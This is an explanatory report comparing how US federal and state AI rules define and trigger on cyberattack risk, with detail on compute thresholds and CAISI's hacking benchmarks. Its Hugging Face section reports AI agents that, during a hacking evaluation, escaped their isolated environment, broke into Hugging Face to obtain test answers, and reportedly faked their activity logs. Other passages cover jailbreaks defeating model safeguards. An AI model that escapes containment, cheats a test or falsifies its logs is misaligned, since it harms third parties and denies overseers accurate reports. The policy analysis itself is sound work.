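# Cyberattack risk in frontier AI proposals: US federal bills, other US states, China and the United Kingdom

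## How a law on AI can be triggered by cyberattack risk

Since 2023, governments have been writing rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These rules focus on a few severe dangers, nearly always including cyberattack, and leave most other harms to other laws. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that every US state bill it examined covers the same two core dangers. The first is a model helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the second is a model committing a serious crime or a cyberattack with little human control.

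A law's triggers are the conditions that bring a model, a developer or an event under its duties. Two laws that both mention cyberattacks can have different triggers, and so apply to quite different events.

### The four parts of a frontier AI rule

A frontier AI rule has to specify which models or developers it covers, which dangers it addresses, how large the harm must be, and what duty it imposes.

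Most US rules apply only to models or developers above a certain size. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, for its most demanding duties, and the European AI Office can also designate individual models below that threshold.

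Lawmakers usually describe a danger by both the harm and how it comes about, such as mass death from a weapon that the model helped to build. US bills list only a few ways that the harm can come about. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, adds dangers to society at large, such as mass manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Whether a law applies also depends on the size of the harm. According to CSIS, current US bills set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European rules make a serious cybersecurity breach reportable in itself, within five days. The threshold gets less attention than the list of dangers but often matters more, because a law that names cyberattacks but covers only billion-dollar ones will rarely apply.

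Once a law applies, the developer's duties are mostly paperwork, backed by penalties. The frameworks that CSIS compared all call for developers to write a safety framework (a document saying how they assess and reduce severe risks), publish at least part of it, assess their models and act on what they find. Most also require developers to report serious incidents. The most drastic duty proposed in California, to have a means of shutting a model down completely, was in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. None of the newer state bills includes it.

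### Compute, capability, harm and uplift

A compute threshold applies a law to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, so it covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, even if the second model is better at hacking. The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can know before training starts whether the law will apply.

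A threshold based on training computation does not measure danger directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would fall below California's threshold, although US government tests suggested that outsiders could hijack them, or talk them out of their safety rules, far more easily than comparable American models. More efficient training could also keep more capable models below the threshold. It is hard for people outside the companies to tell which developers exceed it. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, none of which built any of those three models. Developers seldom publish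 their training computation, so both counts rest partly on inference. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

A capability trigger applies a law to a model based on what the model can do, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, a law could cover any model able to break into a simulated company network without human help. A model that did this in a laboratory would be covered immediately, even if no one had used it for a crime. Such a rule needs a test, a threshold score and someone competent to run the test, and the threshold will need revision as models improve.

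A harm trigger depends on an outcome, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The outcome may have already occurred, as with a duty to report every incident in which a model causes more than $1 billion in damage, or it may only be foreseeable. A developer can assess foreseeable harm before releasing a model, but can report actual harm only afterwards.

Uplift is the added ability that a model gives a person who is trying to do harm. A model gives a great deal of uplift to an untrained person who uses it to shut down a hospital's network, but little to a professional who could have done the same thing anyway and only saves an afternoon. Rules based on uplift cover human attackers who use a model as a tool, while other rules cover what the model does by itself. SB 53 uses the first approach for weapons and the second for cyberattack.

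### The baseline: catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 is a useful baseline because other states have followed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting: California, New York and Illinois. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 put much of that approach into law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the power to check.

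The law revolves around the term "catastrophic risk." In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, or use or release of, a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; or
- property worth more than $1 billion destroyed, damaged or lost.

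The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
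- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's definition covers a model's assistance only in the item on weapons. If a model coaches someone through making a nerve agent and 60 people die, the case fits the definition. If a model coaches a criminal through an attack on a payment network and the losses reach $2 billion, the case does not fit as long as the criminal is directing the work. It would fit if the model carried out the same attack with nobody meaningfully in charge. The definition therefore excludes the most common picture of AI-enabled hacking, in which a person carries out an attack with help from a very good AI assistant.

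That result seems slightly at odds with the law's preamble, in which the legislature lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its concerns and mentions both malicious use and malfunction. The wording is also open to dispute because SB 53 does not define "cyberattack" or specify whose oversight counts. A criminal who launches an agent on Friday and checks the results on Monday arguably has not supervised it. "Property" expressly includes intangible property, which should help the clause cover attacks that destroy data but leave the machines intact. The clause excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

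A developer comes under SB 53 because of the amount of computation it uses, not because of cyber risk, and its revenue determines how heavy its duties are. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a covered developer must consider and write about. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The framework must also describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so each company sets its own capability trigger. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Governor of California, 2025).

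### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

When SB 53 passed, the idea that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack was still largely a forecast. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human steering. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software first. In a later update, Anthropic said that releasing such abilities widely would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its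 knowledge, any other developer had yet built. By October, it was offering vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work.

The release gave lawmakers a real case of dangerous capability without harm. Anthropic had reported no attack and no victim, so a trigger based on actual damage would not have applied. SB 53 could at most have required Anthropic to assess the model and disclose the results. It gives the state no power to hold a model back, and Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. A cyber capability trigger is also harder to write than one for nerve agents, because the same skill serves both attack and defense. CSIS credits Mythos with prompting the first serious discussion of government review before release under a federal administration opposed to most AI regulation, though the resulting executive order in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

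### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

On July 16, 2026 Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an isolated environment and with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. The agents left that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Axios' *Hugging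 Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as a shift from hacking that AI assists to hacking that AI leads, the same distinction that SB 53 makes.

The conduct in the breach seems to match California's cyberattack clause, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion and nobody was hurt, so it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*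 that the breach arguably did not meet all of these conditions. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, and they could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that the nonprofit evaluator METR had found the agents faking parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that deception occurred. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was meant to measure hacking. The state still took a restrictive view of the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach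 "did not meet the threshold." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

The breach also showed that a model can be dangerous before its release. SB 53 requires much of its paperwork when a developer releases a model, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would have met this trigger, which would not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

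## Executive Order 14110 and its cyber definition

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, contained the first legal definition of a frontier model to name offensive cyber capability. The definition was written to cover models based on what they could do, but the government had no test for that capability, and in practice the order's reporting duties depended on a compute threshold. California later adopted the same threshold in SB 53 but not the definition.

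### Section 3(k), phrase by phrase

The order's term for a frontier model is "dual-use foundation model." A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Under section 3(k) of the order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, a model has to meet five conditions:

- its training data are broad;
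- its training generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- it is useful in a wide range of contexts; and
- it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" in work that could seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health or safety.

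The first four conditions fit almost any large language model. One of them contains the definition's only number, "tens of billions" of parameters, which is imprecise. It presumably means at least 20 billion, though a lawyer could argue for 10 billion. A specialized hacking model with 8 billion parameters would fall outside the definition, however capable it was.

The fifth condition concerns danger, and the order gives three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might escape human control through deception. The cyber example is a model "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many possible targets. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software, and exploitation means using the flaw to break in.

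The order does not define "high levels of performance." A model could find more flaws than an average programmer and still do worse than a specialist or the scanning software that security teams already run, and the order does not specify which comparison counts. It also sets no limit on the cost, time or skill involved in "easily modified," which could mean an afternoon of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialized set of data) or months of work by an expert team. The phrase still makes a developer responsible for considering what other people could easily turn its model into.

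"Powerful" might refer to the damage, the sophistication of the attack or the number of victims. The requirement of a wide range of targets may not cover a model that can break into only one type of industrial controller, even if half the country's water plants use that type. "Automated" leaves open how much of the work a person may still do. The definition joins discovery and exploitation with "and", so a model that finds flaws but cannot write the attack code arguably falls outside it, as does one that only writes convincing scam emails. These limits are less strict than they appear because the words "such as" precede the examples, so a model could also qualify through some other serious risk.

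The cyber example is vague, but its word "enable" covers attacks that a human directs with a model's help, which SB 53 leaves out. The example also sets no minimum for deaths or losses.

Section 3(k) has no exception for defensive work, although the government wanted to use the same capability to defend its own systems. Section 4.3(b), which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces, gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems.

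Under the definition's last sentence, a model still counts even if its developer supplies it with safeguards against misuse. The order doesn't explain why, but a fairly obvious reason is that safeguards block the use of an ability without removing it. Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals with prompts, fine-tuning can remove them, and a thief who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's filters. Developers also switch safeguards off themselves, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. If safeguards had exempted a model from the definition, whether the government heard about it would have depended on the developer's own belief that they worked. The drawback is that the definition puts a carefully protected model in the same category as an unprotected one.

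### From the definition to reporting duties

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights, how those weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior.

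The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas including cybersecurity. Until the red-teaming guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them. This was the order's most direct attempt to learn how well models could hack, but it left a large gap because companies that had not run such tests had nothing to report. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to delay a release.

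Commerce also had to set the technical conditions that would determine which models fell under the reporting duties. In the meantime the order supplied its own:

| What a company had or was building | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

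A company could therefore work out whether it had to report without asking if its model was any good at hacking.

### Why 10^26

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024) noted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that scholars and some AI companies had already supported a threshold on training computation. The main argument for it relies on scaling laws, the pattern that models trained with more computation make fewer prediction errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, including dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler (2024) added in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a cloud provider can check how much computation was used without seeing trade secrets, and that the amount rises with cost, so small companies mostly fall below the threshold.

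None of this explains the choice of 10^26 in particular. The order seems to have used that number mainly because it was just above the compute used to train the models of the day. Nearly a year later, Commerce still judged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 1047, saw this as a merit, arguing in a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* that the threshold excluded many models already known to be incapable of critical harm.

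*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by ABC News, found "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted but considered them about the best measure available.

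### Estimating training computation

One way to estimate a model's training computation is from its size and its data. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, each parameter accounts for about six operations: two in making a prediction and four in working out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

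6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

*Data-Centric AI Governance* lists the same figure, about one-sixteenth of the threshold. It estimates 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a little over a fifth of the threshold.

The estimate can also start from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, for example 53,000 chips running for ten weeks. Real training runs often achieve less than half a chip's top speed, so a developer would need more than twice as many chip-weeks.

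The order's threshold for models is a total of 10^26 operations, while its threshold for clusters is a speed of 10^20 operations per second. News reports have confused the two. A cluster running at that speed would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

### How the threshold can miss a capable hacker

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it on software flaws and working exploits. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the computation, which brings the total to 3.03 × 10^25, less than a third of the interim threshold. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. At the top of that range, the model could perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations. It might well meet the definition in section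 3(k), but the interim threshold would not have required its developer to report it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimization techniques and new model designs as other ways to raise capability without more computation. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for specialized biology models, but not for models trained mainly on code.

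Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Pistillo and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler would use capability tests, not the amount of computation, to decide which precautions a developer must take. This addresses the complaint that thresholds burden large but harmless models, because closer scrutiny can clear them. It helps less with small models that are good at hacking, because they fall below the threshold and don't receive that scrutiny.

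### Foreign customers of US cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) of the order separately addressed cyber risk from foreigners renting American computers. It relied on the national emergency over malicious hacking that President Obama declared in 2015 and on a January 2021 order about foreign use of US cloud services. It required Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity." The idea of using cloud providers as a checkpoint was already being discussed. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that providers can easily total a customer's computation because they bill for chips by the hour.

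The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, collecting names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report large training runs.

The definitions in this proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), are much broader than section 3(k). "Malicious cyber-enabled activities" are unauthorized attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. A model qualifies if it could "aid or automate aspects" of such activity, and the examples include vulnerability discovery, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), denial-of-service attacks and disinformation.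 Read literally, that would cover most competent chatbots, so the rule's actual scope again depended on technical conditions that Commerce would set later. The order's interim test for these models was 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size limit.

Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks in their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They advised Commerce to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies had agreed to matching rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer could avoid a report by renting computers in another country.

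### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

Commerce first collected the reports on frontier models through a mandatory survey sent to companies on January 26, 2024. On September 11 it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would notify the department every quarter if it had done a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one in the next six months. Commerce would then send questions on security, weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After a notification, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

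The draft repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model almost word for word, but the duty to notify depended on computation alone. Commerce kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the network speed in the test to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data center. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, a choice that can double or halve a company's total. "Training" included fine-tuning, but the draft did not specify whether a company should add up separate runs on the same model.

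Because the Defense Production Act concerns the industrial base, Commerce had to justify the rule as a matter of military supply. It argued that arms makers and security companies would need these models, that the models could be hacked, and that adversaries could use them against the country. Commerce expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and Commerce did not finalize the rule before the administration changed.

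### Revocation, and what outlived the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda listed in The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Actions that agencies had already taken under Executive Order 14110 did not lapse automatically. A second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

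A related export rule lasted a few months longer. Commerce had issued the rule on January 15, placing controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced "dual-use" models. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department announced on May 13 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

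The legal authorities behind the order outlasted it. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump confirmed that the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking "remains in effect," and the 2021 order on cloud services was not among those revoked. The government therefore kept a legal basis for checking the identity of foreign cloud customers, although AGORA still listed the cloud rule as a proposal that March. The Defense Production Act also remains in force, so a president could probably order another survey of AI developers without new legislation.

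The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up after the order, continued under a new name, and state lawmakers kept using the 10^26 threshold. The federal government returned to a cyber definition in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those of the 2023 order, but the new order uses a classified test of cyber capability to identify the models it covers.

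## How the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests cyber capability

The US government's civilian tester of AI models is a small office within NIST, known for most of 2025 and 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). To test a model for cyber risk, CAISI gives it hacking tasks, measures how far it gets, and compares its score with other models' scores. CAISI has not published a score at which it considers a model dangerous, and its results don't legally require developers to do anything.

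### From safety institute to CAISI

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after Executive Order 14110. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested the hacking skills and other abilities of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

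According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors in them, and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In March, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas, which helps to explain why most of the center's published cyber results are about Chinese models.

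By November 2026 the center had its present name, which replaces "AI" with "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term. It ran all of its published tests under its earlier names.

### Access to models and the legal effect of a result

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and officials from other agencies may take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

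Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards, because refusals in the public version could make a model look less capable than it is. Developers can switch off system-level safeguards, such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, but model-level safeguards are refusals that the model learned in training. In comparisons published in July 2026, CAISI tested US models with system-level safeguards off and model-level safeguards active, so the scores could still understate what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

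These agreements are voluntary, and a test result has no legal force of its own. If a model is alarmingly good at hacking, CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies, but the agreements give it no power to delay the release. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements." The National Security Agency uses a separate, classified test to determine which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

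A result could still matter commercially, because CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations of AI products for the government platform USAi. But cooperating with CAISI does not guarantee a developer good relations with the government. The trade publication CIO Dive noted that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company was taking part in CAISI's evaluations.

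### The hacking tasks

CAISI's published cyber results come mainly from three kinds of task. One is *CTF-Archive-Diamond*, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. In each, the model must break into a deliberately flawed program or system to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The score is the percentage of challenges the model completes.

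*ExploitBench*, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests the model on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for reaching any of 16 markers of progress, which range from making the program crash to reading and writing its memory at will and finally running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the percentage of available markers that the model reaches across all the vulnerabilities.

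ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits a flaw it is told about at the start, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at finding new vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14110 included both discovery and exploitation in its cyber example, and Claude Mythos Preview alarmed governments partly because it found so many flaws by itself.

The third kind of task is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. The range in CAISI's published work, "The Last Ones," imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It starts after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether a model can break in.

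In all of these tests the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results before deciding what to do next. CAISI limits how much work it may do. On CTF-Archive-Diamond the limit is one million "weighted" tokens, counted as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads earlier material at each step. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million tokens of distinct material, and takes in 15 million tokens including rereading. Its total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 930,000, just within the limit. These limits make comparisons fairer, but a criminal group or a government could run a model for longer and might get further.

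### Combining the scores

CAISI combines results from different benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model succeeds is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. Because the method also estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that attempted different sets of tasks.

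CAISI then expresses ability on a points scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The scale can show that one model is several months behind another, but it does not define a threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. The DeepSeek figures combine five subjects, including mathematics and natural science, and cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier therefore describes general ability. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks alone.

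### Results on Chinese models, with US models for comparison

All the model evaluations that NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because the developers publish the weights. The evaluations include US models for comparison, which is how CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview became public.

CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The 2026 test included one cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which CAISI estimated the model's score at 32% from a subset of the challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading US models overall. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and found an overall gap of eight months.

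In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on two cyber benchmarks:

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | no result | 32% (estimated) |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and roughly equal to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The UK institute also found the two models roughly equal on narrow cyber tasks in its own tests. The ranking of the US models depends on the benchmark. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag challenges, by a margin small enough to be chance. A legal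 threshold based on one of these benchmarks could cover different models from a threshold based on the other.

CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published the results on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier assessment reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so scores on a fixed set of tasks can differ by a few points between reports.

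Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage of exploitation, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most cyber-capable models reached it on 20 on average. In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

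The two institutes took that one success as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They cautioned that the range has no defenders or defensive software, that a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers deliberately included a route to the end. A company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

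CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on September 17. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own tests at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the model could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

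### Testing whether safeguards hold

CAISI tests safeguards separately from capability, and for these tests it leaves the US models' system-level protections on. One of its private benchmarks has 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI gives a model the requests directly and then with public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. When a jailbreak had an effect, it often made the answers less detailed.

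CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed, up to 300, before it refused or was blocked. GLM-5.2 never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. Security researchers routinely write exploits, and a request for one need not sound criminal. A model can therefore refuse openly malicious questions and still do most of the technical work for an attack.

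Even good results on these tests would offer limited reassurance about open-weight models, because any user can fine-tune the refusals away. CAISI did not test versions altered in this way. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

### Why a score does not settle whether a model is dangerous

To use one of these tests as a capability trigger, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as passing. A law might cover any model "able to complete" the simulated corporate attack, for example. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier testing completed it in six and seven of ten. If one success in ten attempts were enough, a model with a true success rate of 10% would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so whether the law covered it would depend partly on chance. Requiring five successes would exclude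 nearly all such models, even though an attacker may need to succeed only once.

The law would also need to specify the token limit and the state of the safeguards. The test could become outdated quickly. By July 2026, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the simulated attack at least once, so completing it no longer distinguished one or two exceptional systems.

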